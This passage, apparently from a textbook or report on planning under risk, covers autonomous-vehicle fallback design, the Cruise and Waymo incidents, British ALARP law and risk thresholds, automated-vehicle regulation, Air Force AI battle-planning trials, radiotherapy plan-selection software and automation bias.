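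A fallback plan has to exist before the planner fails. One way to guarantee this is to make every plan end in a safe state. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 22.5 metres to stop. It replans every tenth of a second and covers 1.5 metres in that time. Each plan has two parts, a move for the next tenth of a second and a braking manoeuvre that ends in clear space. The car needs at least 24 metres of clear road for both.

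The car switches to the next plan only if it arrives on time and also ends in a safe stop. Otherwise, the car carries out the braking manoeuvre it already has. As long as the first plan ended in a safe stop, the car always has a safe stop available, however often the planner fails.

Engineers can also assign the fallback to a separate, simple controller, such as one that only brakes within the lane. In this design, called a simplex architecture, a monitor checks each new plan and switches to the simple controller if the plan is late or unsafe. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the simple controller, which is much easier than verifying a planner that handles every kind of traffic.

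The check can be statistical. In the junction paper, Wu and Lyu run each finished plan against 59 new random predictions. If it breaks no rule in any of them, they can say with 95% confidence that its chance of breaking one is at most 5%. In their trials, they evaluated 251 plans that had passed the check, and 250 of them had a chance below 5%. A 5% chance is still much too high for a public road, and the guarantee applies only to plans that met the original limits, so it doesn't cover a plan repaired in an emergency.

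Fallbacks in deployed systems usually have several levels. An analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, lists five for Cruise's driverless cars. With a minor fault, a car could finish its shift. With a more serious one, it would complete its trip under tighter restrictions and then go in for repair. With worse faults, it would either pull over at the roadside or switch to a backup system and avoid places such as junctions as it slowed. If it lost its main driving system, it would stop quickly in its lane.

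These grades depend on how well the car can still drive, not on its surroundings. The industry calls the final stopped state a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the state with the least risk.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reviewed cases in which a Cruise car became immobilised. According to its *ODI Resume* (2024), none led to a crash or an injury, though the potential risk depended heavily on where the car stood. Hard braking, however, contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a cyclist, pedestrian or other vulnerable road user.

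The guarantee of a safe ending assumes that the car's information about its surroundings is correct and that the final state stays safe for as long as the car remains there. The first assumption failed in a Cruise crash in 2023, and the second failed for Waymo's cars during a power cut in 2025.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her at about 30 kilometres an hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

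According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), after a collision the software either kept the car still or moved it out of traffic, depending on whom or what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. Exponent found that a front impact would have triggered an emergency stop. But just before the collision, the sensors the software relied on could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software classified the collision as a side impact, for which the response was to pull over.

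A map error made things worse. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the rule allowed it to stop, but the map misplaced the edge of that lane. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already moving. The car stopped because the woman's legs made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a malfunction. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres.

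Pulling over after a side impact is a reasonable rule, since a stopped car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The software had recorded a side impact, but pulling over was a terrible response to the collision that had actually happened. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software chose a response by category and got the category wrong, so a longer search through possible manoeuvres would not have corrected the error. It was therefore not a case of stopping at a local optimum.

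A better check before moving could have prevented the pullover. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should establish where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it, before it moves, and that a short wait for remote staff is justified. He raises the possibility that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic encouraged the hasty pullover. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said the updated version would have kept the car still.

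### The Waymo cars that waited

Waiting for remote staff can also be dangerous. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road.

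*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reported that city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put the fleet at about 1,000 cars, so some must have stopped more than once. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) reported that workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. One emergency worker spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

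A queue like this can grow very quickly. Suppose ten remote workers each handle two requests a minute, or 20 in total. If 30 arrive every minute, 200 cars are waiting after 20 minutes, and the last of them will wait another ten. These numbers are only an illustration, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it had per car. Stopped cars can also hold up others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and warned that such a jam may be hard to clear with a system that treats each car as independent.

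When a single car reaches a dark junction, asking for confirmation is a sensible precaution that takes a few seconds. It became harmful when hundreds of cars relied on the same remote workers, on a night when ambulances and fire engines needed the roads. The regulator's count of crashes and injuries for Cruise's immobilised cars would not have included delays to ambulances.

The Waymo stops were not local optima either. The cars already had a workable way to cross and were waiting for approval. Nothing in the company's account suggests that their planners had chosen the best of several similar plans and missed a better one.

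Waymo responded by sending its cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions without requesting a check. This shortens the queue by removing a precaution that the company had introduced, and it addresses only one reason the cars stop. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars that could not get through flooded streets caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

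A more general remedy would be to limit how long the car stays stopped. If nobody answers within, say, 30 seconds, the car could move slowly to a place that leaves room for a fire engine, provided it has checked that nobody is underneath or in the way. Operators could also test their fallback plans with the whole fleet stopping at once, since a test with a single car would not have revealed the queue.

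## Who decides what is acceptable

The lorry's operator has so far set risk limits of 40, 45, 50 and 60 expected deaths per million journeys. No measurement can show that a risk of 50 is acceptable and a risk of 51 is not, because a limit on risk is a judgement about how much danger some people may impose on others, and for what benefit. The operator gains most from a quicker journey and the people along the road bear most of the risk, so the law rarely leaves that judgement to the operator alone.

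### How Britain sorts risks

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three regions. HSE treats risks in the top region as unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases such as rescue work. Risks in the bottom region are "broadly acceptable", about as small as the risks people ignore in daily life. Risks in between are tolerable if people get something in return, such as jobs or electricity, and if whoever creates the risk assesses it properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically.

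| Boundary | HSE's guideline |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable for a worker | above 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Unacceptable for a member of the public | above 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Broadly acceptable for anyone | below 1 in a million a year |
| Unacceptable for an accident that kills 50 or more people at one major industrial site | above 1 in 5,000 a year |

The first three rows give one person's chance of being killed. The last gives the chance of the accident itself.

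These figures came from negotiation and politics as well as science. HSE first proposed the limit for workers in a document about nuclear power stations, and judged that the limit for the public should be ten times stricter. The last row comes from a decision about Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived close to large industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after some improvements. HSE warns that a limit derived this way may not suit other hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

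The upper limits are poor targets because HSE derived them for the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries do far better. In 1999/2000 about 1 construction worker in 21,000 died in an accident at work, so a building firm that aimed only for 1 in 1,000 would accept about twenty times the industry's actual risk. Engineers still use the figures widely. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues at a risk consultancy called their paper on the subject *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

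Public concern can also outweigh accident statistics. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities. The historic death rate was low, and Britain normally reserved licensing for things like explosives and nuclear plants, but licensing had support in the public consultation.

HSE considered simpler rules and found a fault in each. A fixed limit protects every individual, but regulators often apply it to unrealistic worst cases. Comparing costs with benefits sets no limit on the risk to any one person. Requiring the best available technology ignores cost, and would make a furniture factory be as clean as one that makes medicines. The three regions combine all these rules, with the fixed limit at the top and the comparison of costs and benefits below it. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its guidelines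 for inspectors but did not intend to change these principles.

### The duty to keep reducing risk

Even when a risk is below the upper limit, British law requires employers to reduce it until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). This duty also applies in the broadly acceptable region, although HSE doesn't usually press for further reductions there.

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 case about a coal mine. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary by a legal advice charity, the Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every underground road secure. An owner who failed to do so was liable unless they could prove that it had not been reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith held that this term was narrower than "physically possible", and that the owner must weigh the risk against the money,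 time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner may refuse a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

The test therefore favours safety. The owner has to take a precaution even if it costs slightly more than the harm it would prevent. An owner who did not take a precaution has to show that the sacrifice would have been too great, so an injured miner does not have to prove that the precaution was worth its cost.

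HSE has no formula for when a precaution's cost becomes grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and according to its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the courts have given no authoritative answer either. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from a rule of thumb that HSE gave to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in 1987. For risks to workers, a precaution may cost up to three times its benefit before the cost counts as grossly disproportionate. For risks to the public, the factor is two when the risk is low and ten when it is high.

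Edwards is a narrower legal basis than HSE's heavy use of it might suggest. SHP, a magazine for safety professionals, points out that the case was a personal injury claim, not a criminal case, and that it predates the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, the main law HSE enforces.

### What the safer route costs

Suppose the lorry's operator caps the risk at 50, so the planner returns B. D takes 30 minutes longer, so if each extra minute costs the operator £1, D costs £30 more per journey. Over a million journeys, D would cost an extra £30 million and prevent 40 deaths, or £750,000 per death prevented.

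To tell whether that is a lot, the operator needs a value for a prevented death. British officials call this the value of preventing a fatality. In 2001 HSE used about £1 million, a figure it took from the appraisal of road schemes. It means an average person would pay about £10 to cut their own chance of death by 1 in 100,000. If 100,000 people each paid £10, they would spend £1 million and prevent one expected death among them. The figure is therefore not a price for a particular person's life. According to RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, the industry uses the same kind of value and multiplies it by the expected reduction in risk.

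The current figure is higher. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost of a fatal workplace injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of that, £1,694,000 is for the loss of life itself and the rest for financial costs such as lost output.

| Change of plan | Extra cost per journey | Deaths averted per million journeys | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|
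| A to B | £10 | 30 | £333,000 |
| B to C | £15 | 8 | £1,875,000 |
| C to D | £15 | 32 | £469,000 |
| B to D | £30 | 40 | £750,000 |

Moving from B to D costs about a third of the value placed on preventing the deaths. On these figures, the cost is not disproportionate, let alone grossly so, so ALARP requires D. An operator who accepts B because it meets the cap breaches the duty. A planner that kept looking for worthwhile risk reductions would have kept the operator within the law.

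This result doesn't depend on the exact value of a prevented death. HSE's figures are uncertain, and it recommends testing how much a conclusion changes when the figures change. D would still be required at the 2001 value of £1 million, or if the operator counted only the £1,694,000 for loss of life. The cost of time matters more. Without any extra weight on safety, D stops being worth its cost when a minute costs more than about £3. With HSE's factor of two the figure is about £6, and with the factor of ten it is about £30. HSE would not accept the operator's inability to pay as a reason to do less.

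The comparison can go wrong if the operator looks only at the next safer plan. At £3 a minute, moving from B to C costs about £5.6 million per death averted, 2.5 times the official value. With a factor of two, the operator could reject C as grossly disproportionate and stay at B. But moving straight from B to D costs only £2.25 million per death averted, just under the official value, so the assessment itself has stopped at a local optimum. Starting from the safest plan and justifying each move to a less safe one, as Eastwood and colleagues' planner does, avoids this mistake, provided the search has found D.

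Finding D also takes effort, which Asquith's "time or trouble" presumably includes. Suppose an overnight search costs £1,000. If the lorry makes the trip once, the search and the longer route together cost £1,030 and avert 0.00004 expected deaths. That is nearly £26 million per death averted, more than eleven times the official value, so the operator could reasonably stop at B. If the operator uses the route 100,000 times a year, the same search adds just £250 to the cost of each death averted in the first year. How long a planner should search therefore depends partly on how often people will use the plan.

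A cost-benefit calculation like this can't settle the legal question alone, because HSE does not accept one as the sole argument in an ALARP decision or as a reason to fall below established good practice. If good practice is to keep toxic loads out of a tunnel, an operator can't use such a calculation to justify sending them through it.

### Small risks, many journeys

B's risk of 50 deaths per million journeys is 1 in 20,000 for a single trip, which may sound small. At 100,000 journeys a year, the expected number of deaths is 5 a year under B and 1 under D. Switching from B to D would cost £3 million a year and prevent 4 expected deaths a year.

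A limit on the risk per journey does not limit the expected number of deaths per year, which grows with traffic even if every plan complies. When many firms share the road, this growth is hard for any one firm to notice. Suppose ten firms each make 10,000 journeys a year by B, and each expects one death every two years. If every fatal accident kills one person, each firm has about a 61% chance of a year without a death, which it might take as proof that its limit is safe. Together the firms still expect five deaths a year. A regulator could cap the annual total instead. With a cap of 2 expected deaths a year, the firms could together make 40,000 journeys by B or 200,000 by D.

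HSE's limits on individual risk don't limit the total risk either, because each person's risk falls as more people share the same total. Suppose residents along the route share all of B's risk equally. With 50,000 residents, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed in a year, which is HSE's limit for the public. With 5 million residents, the chance is 1 in a million, the upper limit of what HSE considers broadly acceptable. In both cases, an average of five people die each year. HSE recognises that the total risk across a population can be unacceptable even when each person's risk is low.

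An individual limit can rule out the plan with the fewest deaths. Suppose 500,000 people share B's risk and only 5,000 live near D's bypass. If every lorry took D, each of those 5,000 would face a 1 in 5,000 chance of death a year, twice the limit for the public. The operator could therefore send at most half the lorries that way, and the total would be 3 expected deaths a year, 2 more than if all the lorries took D. People would disagree about whether to accept those 2 extra deaths to avoid concentrating the danger on a few people, and a planner has no way to determine who is right.

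Moving danger from one group to another also affects the ALARP calculation. HSE's guidance for its major-hazard inspectors, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, requires them to offset any risk that a precaution transfers to other people against the precaution's benefits. The lorry's R already includes this transferred risk if it counts everyone on every route. A planner that counted only deaths in the city would underestimate the risk of a bypass through a village.

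HSE assesses the risk to workers using a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure. This prevents an employer from lowering the assessed risk by regularly dismissing staff and hiring new ones, which would reduce each person's exposure without making the work safer. Similarly, a haulier that rotated its lorries among ten equally dangerous routes would cut each household's risk without preventing any deaths, although it would share the danger more evenly.

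### German, British and EU rules for automated systems

ALARP applies to employers in general. Newer laws deal with automated systems directly, and they define acceptable risk in quite different ways.

Since 2021, Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act has required driverless vehicles to have an accident avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one of several legally protected interests, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

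In planning terms, the rule ranks life above property and bans certain weights, so a car may not swerve towards an older pedestrian to spare a younger one. It is less clear whether the rule allows the vulnerability values that Wu and Lyu's planner gives to different road users, because being on foot may count as a personal characteristic. The rule also gives no figure for acceptable risk. Both B and D put lives at risk, so ranking life above property doesn't determine how many minutes the lorry should spend on safety, and the rule adds only a general duty to reduce harm.

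Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles after consulting businesses, road users and road safety groups. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. Careful and competent drivers are a stricter standard than average drivers, who are sometimes tired, drunk or distracted.

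A comparison with humans is still a threshold. Suppose a careful human driver would cause 60 expected deaths per million journeys on route B, and the driverless lorry would cause 50. The lorry is safer than the human driver, but its risk is still five times that of route D. A comparison of driving skill does not address whether the operator should have used route D, which is a question for ALARP.

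The EU's AI Act leaves more to the company that develops the system. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to identify foreseeable risks and to eliminate or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. The Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, but it requires providers to test their systems against measures and probabilistic thresholds that they define beforehand, which makes it harder to choose a limit after seeing the results.

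These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as dispatching ambulances or controlling safety functions in an electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Driverless lorries fall mainly under separate laws on vehicle approval, so Article 9 would not directly determine the choice between B and D.

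### For and against a fixed threshold

A fixed threshold lets residents and operators know in advance which risks are forbidden. An inspector who trusts the risk estimate can check that B's 50 is within a cap of 50 without seeing any other plan. To check ALARP, the inspector needs to know which plans the operator rejected and what they would have cost, and must also decide how much disproportion is gross, which two competent inspectors might disagree about.

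Thresholds are also quick to apply. A car in traffic has time to compare a risk with a number, but not to prepare a legal argument for each manoeuvre. HSE itself relies on fixed standards for most everyday hazards. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the guard must be in place however briefly the machine runs. HSE also warns against "paralysis by analysis", where people use the need for more information as an excuse to delay a decision.

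The main objection to a threshold is that it encourages people to stop early. Once B meets the cap, neither the planner nor the operator has a reason to look for D. A regulator can't easily fix this by choosing a stricter number, because one limit has to cover easy cases as well as hard ones. If some cities have no route with a risk below 50, a national cap of 20 would stop deliveries there, while a cap of 50 would leave the lorry's operator free to ignore a bypass with a risk of 10. A fixed cap also stays the same when a new road opens, whereas ALARP takes account of new options because HSE expects regular reviews.

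Whoever sets the cap can choose it to suit themselves. An operator who has already seen the four plans and wants B can announce a cap of 50 and describe B as compliant. A cap of 41 would have led to D. The choice of unit gives similar freedom, because five deaths a year can look large as an annual total and tiny as a rate per resident. Requiring the operator to publish the cap before the search would help, but an operator who knows the roads well can guess what each cap will produce. It is safer for someone who doesn't profit from the quicker route to set the cap.

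HSE's 2001 rules for the most dangerous workplace chemicals combined both approaches. Employers could never let exposure exceed a maximum limit, and they had to reduce it as far below that limit as was reasonably practicable. A planner can likewise reject any plan with a risk above 50, then score the rest by adding the cost of time to the value of the expected deaths. At £1 a minute and £2.264 million per death, B costs £153 per journey, C costs £150 and D costs £93. To favour safety as the law requires, engineers can multiply the value of the deaths by two or more, which increases D's cost advantage.

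The cap is still useful when time is short. If the planner has found only B by the morning, the operator can send the first lorries that way and continue the search overnight. At 100,000 journeys a year, using B instead of D adds about 0.01 expected deaths over one day, but four over a year if the operator keeps B because it meets the cap.

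## How people choose among machine-made plans

Planning software often leaves the final choice to a person. The lorry's operator might see plans A, B, C and D on a screen and pick one, or see only B and approve it. Either way, the operator can choose only among plans that the software has found and displayed. Military planners and radiotherapy clinics have both tried this approach, and their results give some idea of how much a human choice adds.

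### Battle plans in seconds

The US Air Force has run a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each one, programmers from several companies and the Air Force spend about two weeks building planning software with air battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The battle managers test the software in simulated combat.

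The first DASH sprint, in April 2025, dealt with deciding which actions were possible and permitted in a given situation, such as an attack, a rescue or a resupply. According to the official announcement, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), crews worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the software. They decided about seven times as fast with the software, and its error rate was about the same as people's. Practice may explain part of the gain in speed, because the aided run came second.

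In the second DASH, in July 2025, people and software chose weapons for targets. People produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. But Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) also reported that some of the software's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who was on the team running the experiments, described the errors as subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of choosing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloudy weather.

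Other accounts of the same experiment are more favourable. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, described the software's accuracy as "on par" with people's. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop in *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and that a single correction would have raised this above 90%. He put the gain in speed at sixteenfold, while Breaking Defense calculated 400-fold from the number of plans per minute. The two figures probably measure different things.

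The third DASH, in September 2025, required complete courses of action, including supporting aircraft, fuel, timing and routes. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best program's plans were "viable" and tactically valid, compared with 48% of plans by people from the US, Canada and Britain. The people took about 19 minutes, and the software took less than one.

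Ohlund cautioned against reading too much into the comparison. He told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*) that the organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Participants had to read about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and often forgot or misremembered the details. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company with the 97% score had also reworked all the briefing data into a form its program could use. None of the six companies' programs was ready for operational use.

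The test may also have been easier for the software because the simulation did not fully include weather, so staff announced effects such as closed airfields by hand. The 97% therefore doesn't show that the programmers had fixed the kind of error Claude described, in which a plan looks sound but cloud cover makes it unworkable.

In May 2026 the Air Force ran an experiment, MASH, that linked programs for three decisions: what to do about a target, which weapon or other system to use, and how to support it. A captain quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* said his team had needed up to an hour for one task and could now do five or six in that time. Linking programs can also make an error more likely. If each of three programs is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. The Air Force released no such figures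 for MASH, and Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that the analysis was "ongoing".

Another DASH followed in July 2026, with rules of engagement that changed during the simulation. Ohlund said in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the experiments were moving towards problems with "no perfect answer", where people have to weigh trade-offs. The announcement gives no figures for speed or viability.

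### What "viable" leaves out

The viability figures count how many plans passed a threshold but don't measure how good those plans were. Suppose the lorry's operator counts a plan as viable if it takes at most 70 minutes and risks at most 80 expected deaths per million journeys. All five plans pass, even the dominated plan E. A program that always returned A would score 100%, although A has eight times the risk of D. A program that returned D nine times in ten and an unworkable plan otherwise would score 90%, but it would be much better for an operator who could recognise the unworkable plans.

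The Air Force's call for bids for the experiment on courses of action, posted on the public contracts site BidNet Direct, lists four criteria: speed, correctness, completeness and user experience. It also covers the operator's confidence in the solution. It does not include a measure of how far plans were from the best.

Nobody can calculate the optimal battle plan as they can the optimal schedule for a power station, because the outcome of a battle plan depends on what the enemy does. But the Air Force could compare plans with one another. It could run each plan many times against the same simulated enemies and report losses, fuel use and the chance of success. It could also let a planner run all night on the same problem and measure how much better its plans were than those produced in eight seconds.

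The Air Force runs the programme, hopes to use the software, and did the scoring itself. Its scores may be right, but outsiders have little to check them against. The published accounts of the third DASH give the score of only the best program and don't name the companies. They also don't say how many plans the 97% and the 48% are based on, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Comparing the best of several programs with people's overall result favours the software, since the best program may have been partly lucky.

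### Moving along a front with sliders

Radiotherapy planners face a similar choice but have more time and better measurements. Their software can calculate the dose to each organ, and clinicians can see how much the dose to one organ must rise to lower the dose to another.

Howard, Meara and colleagues (2025), in *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization (MCO)*, describe how clinicians choose among plans in Eclipse, a widely used planning program. The planner chooses N objectives, such as the dose to a salivary gland, and the program computes 3N + 1 plans on the Pareto front, or 31 plans for ten objectives. The screen shows a slider for each objective. When the clinician moves one to reduce the dose to an organ, the program blends the computed plans, redraws the dose map and updates the range still available on the other sliders. The clinician can also lock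 a slider so that later changes cannot undo an earlier choice.

Howard and colleagues used the sliders to replan treatment for ten people with throat cancer, trying to spare the muscles used in swallowing. They protected the spinal cord and brainstem first, then the dose to the main tumour areas, then the swallowing muscles. In effect, they applied a priority ordering by hand, with limits that kept each later step from undoing the earlier ones.

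| Organ | Average reduction in mean dose (gray) |
|---|---|
| Upper and middle swallowing muscles | 2.0 |
| Lower swallowing muscles | 3.4 |
| Salivary gland on the side away from the tumour | 2.6 |
| Voice box | 3.9 |

In exchange for these gains, the dose was less even and less closely shaped to the tumour, and the brainstem received more radiation, though still well below its limit. In three of the ten plans, coverage of the area that needed the lowest dose fell slightly short of the target. The study included only patients whose original plans had missed a limit for the swallowing muscles, so the sliders might help less with typical patients. It compared computer-calculated doses and did not track patients' swallowing.

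The chosen plan depends on who moves the sliders. Howard and colleagues cite two prostate cancer studies in which oncologists gave up more target coverage to spare the rectum than physicists or planning staff did. All three groups might choose undominated plans, but the patient would receive a different treatment from each.

The plans a clinician can choose from also depend on the plan the program starts with. Eclipse builds its front around one existing plan, which Howard and colleagues made with a program that predicts achievable doses from past patients. This keeps the sliders within a clinically sensible range, but the clinician may not see a very different plan outside that range.

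### From the screen to the machine

The plan on the screen usually differs slightly from the one the patient receives. The sliders blend ideal beam strengths, but the machine has to produce them with metal leaves that have a limited speed. After the clinician chooses a plan, the program converts it into leaf movements and recalculates the dose more accurately.

In Howard and colleagues' ten cases, conversion changed mean doses by up to 0.7 gray and maximum doses by up to 1.8. These changes matter most near a limit. The limit for the spinal canal was 50 gray, so a plan that showed 49 gray on the screen could end up at 50.8 if conversion raised the dose by the full 1.8. Conversion could also reverse the order of two plans that differ by half a gray. Clinicians therefore need to check the final plan against every limit and, when the choice was close, look again at the alternative.

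Howard and colleagues also ran the same calculation ten times for one patient, and the program did not produce the same front each time, so a clinician could see somewhat different trade-offs depending on the run.

### Software that picks the compromise

Some clinics have tried to do without the sliders. In *Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a program that plans treatment for prostate and pelvic cancer at a group of hospitals in Maryland. It computes the front, takes the plan that gives every objective equal emphasis, converts it for the machine and refines it. A member of the planning staff then edits the plan, and a physician approves it.

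Many other automated planners learn from data on past patients. Huang and colleagues point out that these planners need large, carefully prepared datasets, can do worse on anatomy missing from that data, and often give users little idea of how they reached a plan. Their program uses only the current patient's scan and a fixed list of objectives. But giving the objectives equal emphasis is still a judgement about what matters, just as equal weights on the lorry's rescaled time and risk implied a value for a life.

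Four experienced planners first rated the program's plans for the same ten past patients.

| Planner | Ready to use | Acceptable after changes a physician might prefer | Needs more optimisation | Total acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 80% |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 90% |

The average was 82.5%, but only a quarter of the ratings were "ready to use". Planner 3 rated none of the plans ready to use, even though all four planners looked at the same ones, so whether a plan passes can depend on who checks it. Huang and colleagues later found a similar overlap, in which plans with the same fault were sometimes rated acceptable and sometimes not.

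Huang and colleagues also compared the finished program's plans with those clinicians had made for 27 past patients. Most doses did not differ significantly. Where they did, the program's plans generally gave less radiation to nearby organs but slightly more to the hot spots. This comparison is more informative than an acceptance rate because it includes an alternative to each plan, but it doesn't show whether a physician using sliders would have found a better one.

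The clinics then used the program for 41 people awaiting treatment. It took about 10 minutes to produce a prostate plan and 27 minutes to produce a whole-pelvis plan. Staff typically spent another 10 minutes on edits, often to move a hot spot out of the bladder or rectum. One plan had to be redone because the patient had an artificial hip, which the program's standard beam path did not allow for. Physicians sent none of the edited plans back for replanning. After ten months of trials, the hospitals released the program to the whole department in April 2025.

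Huang and colleagues also write that conversion often makes a plan worse, and that nobody can predict where or by how much while computing the front. Their program repeats the conversion step two to five times and then corrects the dose where problems usually appear.

### Hundreds of plans while the patient waits

Radiosurgery with the Gamma Knife leaves less time for planning, because staff often have to scan the patient, make the plan and start treatment on the same day. The machine treats brain tumours and similar growths by focusing many beams on a small target in a series of "shots". The current software has one slider for the dose to healthy tissue and another for treatment time, but it has to calculate a new plan whenever someone moves them.

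da Silva, Hernández Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *A parallel algorithm for generating Pareto‐optimal radiosurgery treatment plans*, calculate the plans in advance. With 21 positions on each slider, there are 441 combinations. The method fixes the possible locations of the shots first, which makes the remaining problem convex. Most of the arithmetic is the same whatever the weights, so the program does that part once and then improves all 441 plans together on a graphics processor.

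The team tested the method on 20 past cases. Computing 441 plans took 3 to 110 seconds, while a standard solver, working on one plan at a time, took up to 14 hours to compute 81. In the case with the most shot locations, the whole process took just under three minutes, including the dose calculations. The plans closely matched the standard solver's in quality. Conversion adds little error because the Gamma Knife delivers separate shots for set lengths of time and has no leaves to move during treatment.

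Nobody has yet shown that the extra choice improves treatment. The test involved no patients awaiting treatment and no clinicians choosing plans, and three of the five researchers work for Elekta, which makes the machine. But the sliders would let a physician see immediately how much healthy tissue another five minutes of treatment could spare. With the current software, someone in a hurry might settle for the first acceptable plan because each further attempt means another wait.

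### Does a human choice make a good-enough plan safe?

Officials and companies often answer worries about machine-made plans by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. By this argument, the planner can stop at a plan that is good enough, because someone will catch any serious fault and choose the best of the remaining plans. The Maryland trial supports part of this argument, since staff found the hot spots and usually fixed them within minutes. But they were specialists doing a familiar task, with a clear written standard and a dose map that showed the fault.

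People may check less carefully when the software is usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies security and technology, lists it among the risks of using AI to support military decisions, especially under stress.

Automation bias can cancel much of the gain from better software. Suppose 30% of one program's plans are faulty, and reviewers who know this catch 90% of the faulty plans. Then 3% of all its plans are faulty and get through. Now suppose only 3% of a better program's plans are faulty, but its reviewers have come to trust it and catch only 10% of the faulty plans. Then 2.7% of all its plans are faulty and get through, so the people who depend on the plans are hardly any safer with the better program.

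These catch rates are invented, and the DASH results can't supply real ones because they cover how fast crews worked and how many plans were valid, but not how often an operator accepted a faulty plan. To measure automation bias, the Air Force could plant known faults in some recommendations, then compare how often operators accept them with how often unaided crews make the same mistakes. Asking operators how confident they are, as the call for bids did, can't replace this test, because confidence is useful only if it is lower when the plan is wrong.

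The Maryland figures have the same gap. Physicians sent back none of the edited plans, perhaps because staff had already fixed every serious problem or because the physicians had begun to trust the process. The trial data are consistent with either explanation.

Distrust can cause harm as well. The War Zone describes an earlier military test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. A person who rejects good plans and accepts bad ones may do worse than the software alone.

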